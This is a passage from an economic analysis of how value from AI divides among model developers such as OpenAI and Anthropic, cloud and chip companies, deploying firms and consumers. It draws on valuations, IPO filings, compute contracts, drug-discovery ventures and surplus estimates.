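Peterson asks whether selling access alone could justify what investors have paid for OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 a funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, when its sales were running at about $24 billion a year. Anthropic's round in May valued it at $965 billion, with sales running above $47 billion a year. Peterson works backwards from each price to the revenue the company would need in ten years' time, using this equation:

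λ × P = [sum over years t = 1 to T of Rₜ × mₜ / (1 + r)^t] + q × R_T × m_T × (1 + g) / ((r − g) × (1 + r)^T)

- P is the price of the whole company in the funding round, and λ is the part of that price that its operations have to justify.
- Rₜ is revenue in year t. It grows at a constant rate from today's level to R_T in the last year, T, which is year ten.
- mₜ is the cash margin, the share of revenue left after costs, taxes and investment. It rises in a straight line from −10% today to its mature level, m_T, in year ten.
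- r is the discount rate, the annual return that investors require.
- g is the growth rate after year ten, and q adjusts how much the later years count.

Peterson's reference case assumes that investors require a 15% annual return, the margin reaches 25%, growth after year ten is 2%, and λ and q are both 1. OpenAI then needs revenue of $1.32 trillion in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. OpenAI's sales would have to grow by 49% a year for a decade, and Anthropic's by 41%. If investors require 10% and the margin reaches 40%, the combined revenue needed falls to $733 billion, and the growth rates fall to 31% for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic.

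The last term of the equation carries most of the weight. For OpenAI in the reference case, it comes to

1,321 × 0.25 × 1.02 / (0.13 × 4.05) ≈ $640 billion,

or 75% of the $852 billion price. Three-quarters of the price therefore depends on cash that OpenAI would earn more than ten years from now, which requires a position that rivals don't erode in the meantime.

| Change from the reference case | Combined revenue needed in year ten |
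|---|---|
| None | $2.79 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $1.21 trillion |
| Mature margin of 40% | $1.68 trillion |
| Both of these | $0.73 trillion |
| Mature margin of 15% | $4.85 trillion |
| Funding-round prices cut by a quarter (λ = 0.75) | $2.07 trillion |
| Negative cash flow for five years and none in the sixth | $3.07 trillion |
| No growth after year ten | $3.16 trillion |
| Value after year ten cut by half (q = 0.5) | $4.56 trillion |
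| Company values of $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | $5.37 trillion |

Doubling today's sales lowers the requirement by only 2–3%. Early losses matter more. In the reference case, OpenAI earns a net $14.6 billion over the first five years, but the *Financial Times* reported in September that the company had projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026–2030. Putting that deficit into the equation raises OpenAI's requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

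The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend about $1 trillion on AI software and services in 2026. If spending reached $5 trillion in 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need 56% of it in the reference case and 15% in the optimistic one. Valuations have also risen since the funding rounds. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so the last row of the table now reflects the market's valuation of Anthropic better than the reference case does.

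Peterson concludes that access sales could be enough under demanding assumptions, and that investors may also be counting on other kinds of income. The calculation can't show what investors were thinking. They may simply expect faster growth or higher margins, or they may have paid too much.

Drug royalties could fill only a small part of the gap. In the reference case, OpenAI needs $330 billion in cash a year by year ten. At the 2% royalty above, supplying 1% of that would take 165 drugs with annual sales of $1 billion each. Narasimhan says the big drug companies together have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years.

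### Stakes in businesses that use AI

A developer can also buy part of a deployer and share in its gains from AI. Peterson's inventory includes several such arrangements, along with scientific ventures that might make money in other ways.

| Business | What the developer is known to have | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Thrive Holdings, whose businesses include accounting and IT services | OpenAI announced a stake in December 2025 | The size of the stake and OpenAI's share of profits |
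| OpenAI Deployment Company, which installs AI and redesigns customers' work around it | OpenAI has majority ownership and control | What OpenAI keeps after paying outside investors |
| A services company that Anthropic launched with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs | Press reports describe a minority stake and a commitment of about $300 million | The exact stake and Anthropic's rights |
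| Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory | OpenAI supplied the model for a joint project | Whether OpenAI has any claim on the resulting product |
| Coefficient Bio, a biotechnology start-up | Anthropic bought it, reportedly for $400 million | Any drug candidate or royalty |

An equity stake gives a developer a share of a business's profit, which is usually much smaller than its sales. If a developer owned 20% of an accounting firm with $100 million of sales and $10 million of profit, its share would be $2 million, and it might receive that money only when the firm paid a dividend or someone bought the stake. Competition from accountants who use the same models could also reduce the profit.

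Ownership may also come with obligations to other investors. Axios reported that investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company would get a minimum return of 17.5%, with profits capped. An earlier report said they could leave after five years, with a guarantee from OpenAI. If the 17.5% applies once to the whole investment, investors who put in $1 billion would have a claim on the first $1.175 billion. OpenAI would get whatever remained, but it might also have to make up a shortfall.

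Service businesses generate little cash compared with what the valuations require. Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms, generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year after buying property and equipment. That amount would cover about 3% of what either developer needs in year ten of the reference case.

A developer's model can help create a lasting product that someone else sells, as in the Ginkgo project. GPT-5 proposed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's laboratory carried them out. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported a 40% lower production cost for one protein, and Ginkgo began selling a reaction mix based on the work. Ginkgo held what Teece calls the complementary assets, since it had the laboratory and sells the product. OpenAI could be paid anything from the price of the tokens to a share of the sales.

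Some deployers decide they don't need an outside developer. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, dropped OpenAI in 2025 and built its own models, because it wanted AI designed around its robots and OpenAI had much broader aims. Peterson sees this as a limit on what developers can capture. A company whose product depends on constantly adapting the model to its own hardware has good reason to do that work in-house.

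### Drugs that developers discover themselves

A developer that owns a drug outright would receive all of the drug's sales revenue instead of 2%, but it would also pay for the trials and for every failure. Isomorphic Labs, which was spun out of Google DeepMind, has its own pipeline of drug candidates. Anthropic has begun similar work by buying Coefficient Bio and setting up a biology laboratory, the latter according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

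Anthropic says that its own programmes will focus on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and on the stages before human trials. In *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), it mentions rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic acquired this work when it bought Mithril Medicine, whose only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. According to a Chinese-language report by 龙玥, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！*, Tranbarger used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipments and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and took one treatment from concept to mouse tests in under 18 months. The first mouse results were positive, and human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

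Drugs for so few patients are unlikely to earn large rents, unless they lead to treatments for more common diseases. Anthropic expects to benefit in another way, by using its firsthand experience to build better models and tools for the rest of the industry. Mithril also suggests how cheap the early stages have become. If one person with Claude can reach mouse tests, many others can too, and the scarce assets will be the money, patients and expertise needed for trials. A sceptic interviewed by Calcalistech, an Israeli business news site, expects Anthropic to find many drugs and then face the same problem as everyone else in making them succeed in trials. OpenAI bought some help with that later work in October 2026, when it acquired Orchestra Bio, whose software coordinates drug development across a company's departments and outside partners.

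Anthropic also works with six organisations that develop medicines, including Bristol Myers Squibb. Some of that work produces assets, such as antibodies, on which a developer could earn royalties. For Divergence Labs, which wants to treat food allergies, Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month with little human help, and three of them did better than the standard drug at one step in early laboratory tests. Other work only saves time, and it's hard to see what a royalty would apply to. Enveda, another partner, used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, which cut more than 25 hours of human review to under three.

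Developing drugs puts Anthropic in competition with some of its customers. Drug companies give Claude unpublished data, and they may share less if they think Anthropic will develop rival treatments, even though its commercial terms forbid training on that data. Read literally, the ban on using Claude to build competing products could also apply to a customer working on the same disease as Anthropic. The company would probably not enforce the ban that way, but a large drug company would want its contract to rule that out.

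### The CRISPR-like enzymes and credit for discoveries

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

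Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Its consumer terms allow training on conversations unless the user opts out, so outsiders have to rely on the company's statement that no such training took place. Two groups searching the same public databases could have found the same enzymes independently.

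The dispute could matter financially if the enzymes turn out to be useful. American patent law generally favours the first inventor to apply, and someone else's unpublished work doesn't normally block an application unless the applicant took the idea from it. So if Anthropic made its finding independently, the Copenhagen team's earlier work would give the team no claim on a patent. There may be little to patent for now, because an invention has to be useful and, as of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. An enzyme in its natural form also isn't patentable in the United States. A modified version or a new method of using it can be, and the patent would belong to whoever conceived it.

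Anthropic's prospectus for investors described the discovery of a "molecular machine" that might become a tool for gene editing, as Turner (2026) notes in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* describes medicine as part of the company's plan to sustain growth and profits. A discovery can therefore raise the price of a developer's shares before it earns anything, and even if it never does.

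Developers gain from mathematics mainly indirectly. In November 2026 OpenAI released an efficient new algorithm for linear programming, the kind of planning problem that the simplex algorithm solves. It answered one of the field's major open questions, as Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). Teece used the simplex algorithm as his example of an invention with almost no protection. The new algorithm has no more protection than that, so anyone may use it. OpenAI could have kept it secret, but then it would have received no credit for solving the problem.

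Mathematicians disagree about who should get that credit. According to *Quanta Magazine*'s *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Being named as an author in a journal confers no legal rights. Naming Claude as sole author might weaken a claim to copyright in the text, as Thaler's application failed after he named his machine as the author. Anthropic would lose almost nothing, because the text of a mathematics paper earns hardly any money.

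### Code and research that improve the next model

The most valuable things developers make with their own models may be ones they never sell. In May 2026 Anthropic said that AI had written more than 80% of its merged code, meaning code its engineers had accepted into its software. According to Peterson, one of OpenAI's business goals is to build an automated AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is for its AI to improve the next AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails.

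An internal research program can be worth far more to a developer than to its customers. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing to serve its models, and its agents find a software change that cuts that cost by 2%. The change saves $200 million a year, so the search would be worthwhile even if it used $10 million of computing. A smaller developer that spends $10 million a year would save only $200,000 from the same change and couldn't justify the search. The large developer also pays no markup on tokens and may have stronger models for internal use than it sells. When capacity is short, though, it gives up the revenue that the same computing would have earned from customers.

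The developer keeps the saving only until rivals make similar discoveries and cut their prices. Secrecy protects these discoveries better than it protects most software, because the code stays on the developer's own machines, where customers can't watch it work. A rival can distil a model from its answers, but it can't learn from those answers how the developer cut its computing bill or organised its research.

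The 80% figure is the share of accepted code that AI wrote, which makes it a poor measure of how large these gains are. A thousand lines of routine tests count for more than ten lines that make training much cheaper. The figure also doesn't show how much less work engineers do to plan and check the code. Peterson adds that faster research raises a developer's income only if customers pay for the better models and competitors don't match them.

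Employees know much of what the developer is trying to keep secret, and they can leave. John Jumper, who helped develop the protein-prediction system AlphaFold at Google DeepMind, has moved to Anthropic. Miles Wang left OpenAI to found a drug-discovery company and, by July 2026, was in talks to raise $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Dina (2026) reported in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that the company had no name or product yet. Investors were mainly valuing the knowledge and skills of Wang and any colleagues, which OpenAI doesn't own.

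## How AI revenue divides among compute owners, model developers and deployers

Model developers have yet to earn much from royalties or in-house discoveries. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. Compute owners, developers and resellers are therefore dividing what customers pay for access to models.

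The price customers pay for AI is much smaller than the value of what they make with it. Everyone from the model developer to the chip maker shares the $2,000 that the firm paid for its paperwork program, and the rest of the program's value never appears in the developer's accounts. A company could take half of all spending on AI and still receive under 1% of what such programs are worth. Much of what a data centre's owner receives pays for chips, buildings and electricity, so its share of spending overstates its rent.

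### Where $100 paid to Anthropic goes

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call the filing the first largely audited look at a leading AI company's finances. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, and the company made an operating loss of $693 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Another $3.2 billion went on sales, marketing and partnerships, as Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, reports. For each $100 that customers paid, the costs were therefore:

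| Cost | Amount | Who receives most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $55 | Cloud companies and other owners of chips and data centres |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $19 | Channel partners, which sell Claude or bring in customers |
| Everything else | $30 | Probably employees |
| Total | $104 | |

The extra $4 is the operating loss. Much of the pay was in shares, which used no cash. Excluding share-based pay and a few other items, Anthropic made a profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The $80.7 billion net loss that made headlines came mainly from a rise in the value of notes and other securities that convert into Anthropic shares, not from payments to suppliers.

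*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Together these exceed its entire computing bill of $8.9 billion, so they must include other costs, probably researchers' pay within the $9.7 billion. That reading fits Anthropic's total costs of about $17 billion, which leave $1.7 billion after serving, research and sales, a plausible amount for administration. If the whole $2.4 billion was for computing, then research and other internal work used the remaining $6.5 billion or so of the computing bill, or $40 of each $100.

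Anthropic's serving cost of $2.4 billion is about 15% of its revenue, which explains the margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. But that margin leaves out what Anthropic pays its channel partners, about $17 of each $100 in revenue. After those fees, Anthropic has about $69 left for research, staff and profit. If it stopped research, it could keep nearly all of that until customers moved to rivals' newer models.

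Margins were much lower a year earlier. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% while revenue rose fourteenfold, so serving took about $88 of each $100 of revenue in the first half of 2025. Total computing costs were twice revenue in that period. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, says the cost didn't rise with demand because Anthropic had committed to its computing capacity in advance. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that each dollar of computing brought in 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter.

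### What cloud companies earn by selling models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through online marketplaces, where businesses can add it to their existing cloud bills. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Sales through Amazon and Google came to $2.16 billion in 2025, and the two companies received about $351 million in fees, or 16 cents per dollar of sales. Reuters calculated the fees from a confidential draft filing, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

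In the public filing, 48% of Anthropic's sales passed through the three big clouds, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report. Fees seem to have risen much faster than sales. Channel partners received $2.7 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion. If all of the extra fees went to the clouds, they took about 35% of those sales, more than twice the 2025 rate. The true rate may be lower, since consulting firms and other resellers are also channel partners. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each cloud company or earns through each, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

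Accounting methods affect how large these shares look, so comparisons between developers need to allow for them. When a customer pays $100 through a marketplace and the cloud company keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of marketing cost. A company that counted only what it received would record $84 of revenue. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that the rules require it to count the whole sale because it sets the price and delivers the service. If Anthropic subtracted the $2.7 billion, its first-half revenue would be about $13.6 billion, and computing would take $66 of each $100 instead of $55.

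Selling through a marketplace also gives the cloud company information and control. Amazon and Google can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms while selling models of their own. At the end of 2025 they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed it. In return, Anthropic reaches customers it would struggle to reach alone, as Teece would expect of an inventor that lacks a distribution network.

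OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft, its early backer, 20% of its revenue. The Information reported that these payments could have reached $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI had met its long-term goals, which implies revenue of about $675 billion. A newer deal saves OpenAI $97 billion, leaving payments of about $38 billion, or less than 6% of that revenue.

The cap also changes OpenAI's incentives. An uncapped 20% share makes every sale less profitable, so it discourages OpenAI from cutting prices to sell more. Once OpenAI has paid the full $38 billion, it keeps all further revenue, and the share has much the same effect as a fixed fee.

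The revenue share was only part of what OpenAI paid Microsoft. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which uses accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so Microsoft received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors made up the difference.

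### From the data centre to the chip maker

A data centre's owner passes on much of what a developer pays it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, for example, according to *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026). Depreciation, the falling value of its equipment, was $1.89 billion. Operating profit was $207 million, but interest on debt was $846 million, so CoreWeave lost money overall.

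Suppose all $55 of the computing cost in each $100 went to a company with CoreWeave's accounts. About $28 would cover depreciation, $24 would cover electricity, rent, staff and other running costs, and $3 would be operating profit. The company would owe lenders $13 in interest, more than its operating profit, so its shareholders would earn nothing even in a year when customers were competing for chips.

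Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, does much better. *赢家通吃，还是百花齐放？* (防冷涂的腊, 2026) reports that Nvidia had sales of $81.6 billion and a gross margin of 74.9% in the quarter to April 2026, so producing the chips cost about a quarter of what customers paid. If three-quarters of the $28 had paid for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would have received $21 and kept $16 after production costs, about as much as Anthropic paid to serve its customers. Nvidia also has to pay for research out of the $16, and it would have been paid years before Anthropic's customers spent the $100.

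The calculation would be quite different at Google and Amazon, which have older, larger cloud businesses and design some of their own chips, so they don't pay Nvidia's margin on those chips. Britain's competition regulator found that Microsoft and Amazon had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which fits the definition of an economic rent much better than CoreWeave's results do.

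### Computing bills that don't depend on demand

In the earlier example of a shortage, whoever held a long lease at the old price gained. Anthropic has signed many long contracts, and reports of their total size range from $276 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*) to $901 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). The totals differ mostly because the reports count different things.

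| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing, including deals that either side can cancel |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases, 70% of it non-cancellable |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Sean | Purchase commitments and leases in the 2 November amendment |
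| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same categories in the 10 November amendment |

The $475 billion includes up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, and about $85 billion for the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. Equipment leases account for most of the increase to $630 billion. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the $750 billion in the draft filing also included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. The November totals are larger partly because they include short-term commitments and leases that haven't started.

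Contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. It can end either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, but can cancel any capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Either side can end the SpaceXAI contracts on 90 days' notice after early 2027, so Anthropic may pay only a small part of the $120.5 billion. However, the $895.4 billion excludes an agreement to buy more capacity on Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125–150 billion.

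About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in computing commitments falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. If revenue rose to $140 billion, these commitments would take about half of it, and if it fell to $60 billion, they would take 118%. Because the compute owners are owed a fixed amount and Anthropic keeps what remains or covers the shortfall, computing's share of revenue depends heavily on how fast customers' spending grows.

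On 30 September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 1.5% of its commitments to suppliers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its capacity around a scenario near the bottom tenth of its demand forecasts. It also had a cushion of $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised only about $141 billion in total, so customers have paid most of its bills so far.

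Cloud companies own part of Anthropic in addition to their fixed claim. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares under a March 2026 agreement and has offered up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion in shares and will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it can recover partly by deducting from what it owes Anthropic for sales. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by such business partners.

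Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic could be worth more than their computing contracts with it. Anthropic was valued at $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, which made each 1% of the company worth $17.5 billion. Amazon's contract is worth at least $11 billion a year on average, and Amazon has to build and run data centres to earn it. If competition between clouds eliminated the profit on computing, Amazon and Google would still gain from a rise in Anthropic's shares.

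### Estimates for the whole industry

Anthropic is only one company, and a fast-growing one, so analysts have tried to estimate the split for the industry. On 28 August 2026 the bank Barclays published an analysis of two hypothetical model developers, which 高 summarises in *AI利润格局*. Lab A earns about 70% of its revenue from selling other companies access to its models for use in their software, as Anthropic mostly does. Lab B earns 80% from subscriptions and pays a partner 20% of its revenue, up to a cap, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft.

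For every $100 of Lab A's revenue, cloud companies receive $35 for running its models and keep $11.80 as operating profit. For every $100 of Lab B's revenue, they receive $41 and keep $19.10. The difference in profit comes from the revenue share. Without that share, the cloud companies would earn the same on each token from either lab.

These figures leave out training, which Barclays estimates takes about 48% of developers' revenue in 2026. It also estimates that cloud companies' AI revenue equals about 90% of developers' revenue in 2026, down from 153% in 2024, and expects 73% in 2028. The $35–40 and the $90 are both correct for what they measure, but the first alone could easily make developers look very profitable, and the second alone could make them look hopelessly unprofitable.

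Anthropic's serving cost of $15 per $100 of revenue is less than half of Lab A's $35. Barclays analyst Ross Sandler warned that actual margins might be higher than the estimates, and he expected margins to fall as competition and the supply of computing grew. Barclays' 90% is well above the $55 per $100 of revenue that Anthropic spent on computing, probably because Barclays' figure covers developers like OpenAI that spend more than they earn.

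Tunguz, a venture capitalist at Theory Ventures, follows the money from the power station to the software that customers buy. He converts every price into dollars per watt of computing equipment per year. The data centre operator charges about $2, which includes about $0.80 for electricity. A company like CoreWeave then charges about $9 for chips it has installed there, and a company that runs models on the chips charges $15. If the maker of the final software has a 40% gross margin, it charges its customers $25. He divides that $25 as follows:

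| Layer | Share of the $25 | Share if software makers' margin is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | 40% | 20% |
| Company running the model | 24% | 32% |
| Owner of the chips, before depreciation | 28% | 37% |
| Data centre | 5% | 6% |
| Power | 3% | 4% |

The last column is a recalculation with the other prices unchanged. Tunguz's finding that software makers get the largest share comes directly from his assumption about their margin, and halving that margin halves their share. This matters because Tunguz invests in young technology companies, and he had to assume the figure most favorable to them.

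The chip owner's 28% is also too high as a measure of profit. Depreciation takes up just over half of CoreWeave's revenue, and subtracting it would reduce the share to about 9%. The other 19% pays for equipment, and Tunguz's chain leaves out the chip makers who receive it. He acknowledges that converting such different prices to a single scale introduces considerable error. The estimate is most useful for showing that a deployer selling software can keep a substantial part of its customers' spending when its product is hard to replace.

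### Concentration at each layer

A company's share of spending is more secure when customers can't easily switch suppliers. An OECD report of July 2026, as 防冷涂的腊 summarises it, found that three companies had about 74% of the cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. In Britain, fewer than 1% of customers change their main cloud provider in a year, because they would have to move data, retrain staff and rewrite software.

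Model developers lose a leading position much more quickly. The OECD counted more than 1,000 active models by early 2025. Around ten companies offered a model that no rival beat on both quality and price, and about 15 more were less than a year behind. Most models lost that position within three months. The price of a text model of a given quality fell almost 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. 防冷涂的腊 concludes that profits are most stable in chips and cloud services, and least stable in models.

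Anthropic's accounts are partial evidence against this conclusion. Margins can rise while prices fall if costs fall faster. If the price of a task drops from $100 to $20 and the cost of serving it drops from $88 to $3, the margin rises from 12% to 85%. Anthropic's margin has improved by about that much. But its research spending supports the conclusion, because a model that loses its lead in three months has to earn back its cost quickly, and the developer must then pay for the next one.

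### Open-weight models and customers who switch

Anyone may download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. Its developer can't charge everyone who uses it, so competing hosts push the price towards the cost of computing. Money that would have gone to a developer like Anthropic goes to the compute owner or stays with the deployer. If work that cost $100 on a closed model costs $10 on an open one, the deployer saves $90, and nearly all of the remaining $10 pays for chips and electricity.

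Companies already have good open models to choose from. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open model, in July 2026. The American host Fireworks runs it on computers in the United States for customers who don't want their data to leave the country. The coding tool Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier Moonshot release. When Cursor uses Composer, it pays for computing but not another developer's markup, and it keeps its relationship with the programmers who use its tool.

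Lower prices alone haven't moved most spending, however. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers kept using closed models despite the price gap, and recent figures are consistent with this. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. That was less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue, which still rose 47% to $17 billion.

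Customers also switch between closed models. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and send more work to whichever has the better model for the task, so a new release can move spending within weeks. Anthropic also gives some customers a reason to leave by selling products that compete with theirs. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few such decisions by bigger companies would cost it a lot of revenue.

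When customers switch models, cloud companies are better protected than developers without their own data centres, even if the developers' models are better. A customer that switches from Claude to Gemini on Google Cloud remains Google's customer. Google loses its fee on Claude but collects the whole price of Gemini.

### Scarce computing and developers' own chips

Computing capacity was scarce in the autumn of 2026, and its price rose. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company was selling some capacity for more than $40 million per megawatt per year, and that new four- and five-year contracts were moving to $20–25 million. The average across its existing contracts is about $9 million. Customers who signed early are therefore getting most of the gain from the shortage for now, which helps explain why CoreWeave lost money despite strong demand for its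 chips.

Anthropic's long contracts protected it from higher prices, but it also bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, at prices that reached $13 an hour per chip. If revenue per dollar of computing had stayed at the second quarter's $2.08, the third-quarter computing bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. Most of that difference probably went to compute owners with spare capacity. When developers' long contracts expire, more of the gain will pass to the owners, unless new data centres have ended the shortage by then.

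Developers can also try to keep some of the margin that cloud companies and chip makers earn. Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and equipping data centres that other companies run, to avoid paying a cloud company's markup on the equipment. It also has a 15-person team working on its own chip, and The Information has reported talks with Samsung about manufacturing one.

Designing its own chips saves a developer money only if it needs enough of them. Suppose designing a chip costs $1 billion, and making it costs a quarter of what Nvidia would charge. A developer that would otherwise spend $2 billion on Nvidia's chips saves at most $500 million, and could lose money if its own design is slower. One that would spend $20 billion saves up to $14 billion. Only the few companies that have committed the most money to computing buy chips on that scale, and several of them, including Google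 and Amazon, are cloud companies that already make their own.

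## What deploying firms, workers, consumers and authors receive

Any value AI has beyond its price goes to the firms that use it, their workers and their customers. With earlier technologies, customers got most of this value.

### What earlier innovators kept

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations had for society. When an innovation lowers the cost of making a product, its owner can hold the price and keep the savings as profit until competition forces the price down. Nordhaus modeled how productivity, prices and profits should move together in that process, and fitted the model to data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He found that innovators captured about 7% of the value at first and then lost roughly a fifth of their remaining profit each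 year.

A simplified version of his calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. If an innovation is worth the same amount every year forever, then

share kept = first-year share × interest rate / (interest rate + yearly loss of profit).

At 10% interest, the share is 7% × 10 / (10 + 20), or about 2.3%. Faster copying would lower it further. If profits from a piece of software shrank at a rate of 100% a year instead of 20%, its maker would keep about 0.6%.

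A different calculation for the paperwork program gives a similar result. The firm's one-year head start is worth about $25,300 after the token bill, or 22% of the program's value to the firm. But if nine rivals then build the same program, they together save another $777,600 over the following four years, and the first firm's gain from its head start is only about 3% of the total.

Some AI companies could keep a much larger share of the value they create than Nordhaus's average. If a model developer captured 30% of the value at first and lost only a tenth of its profit each year, because rivals can't copy the model itself, it would keep 15% overall. Nordhaus averaged over the whole economy, including products such as patented drugs, whose makers keep far more than the average.

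### What AI is worth to the people who use it

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of the benefit to them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated that benefit by offering 1,908 American users money to give up all AI tools for a month. Each user received one offer in March 2026, chosen at random from seven sums between $1 and $500. The share of users who refuse falls as the offer rises, and the area under the curve plotting that share against the offer is the average value of a month's access.

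Users would have accepted an average of $124.50 to give up generative AI for a month, but the median was about $11.40, less than the price of a typical subscription. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% from $116 billion a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

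By comparison, consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for such tools in 2025. Even if Americans had paid all of it, the suppliers' revenue would be less than 8% of the combined total, and their profit would be an even smaller share.

The $172 billion estimate depends heavily on the roughly 12% of respondents who refused even $500 to give up AI. The method counts each of them at exactly $500, which contributes $60 to the $124.50 average. If they would all have refused $1,000 too, doubling the top offer would add another $60, so the estimate could be much too low. It could also be too high, because nobody in the survey actually had to go without AI, and people often overstate what they would demand in a hypothetical trade.

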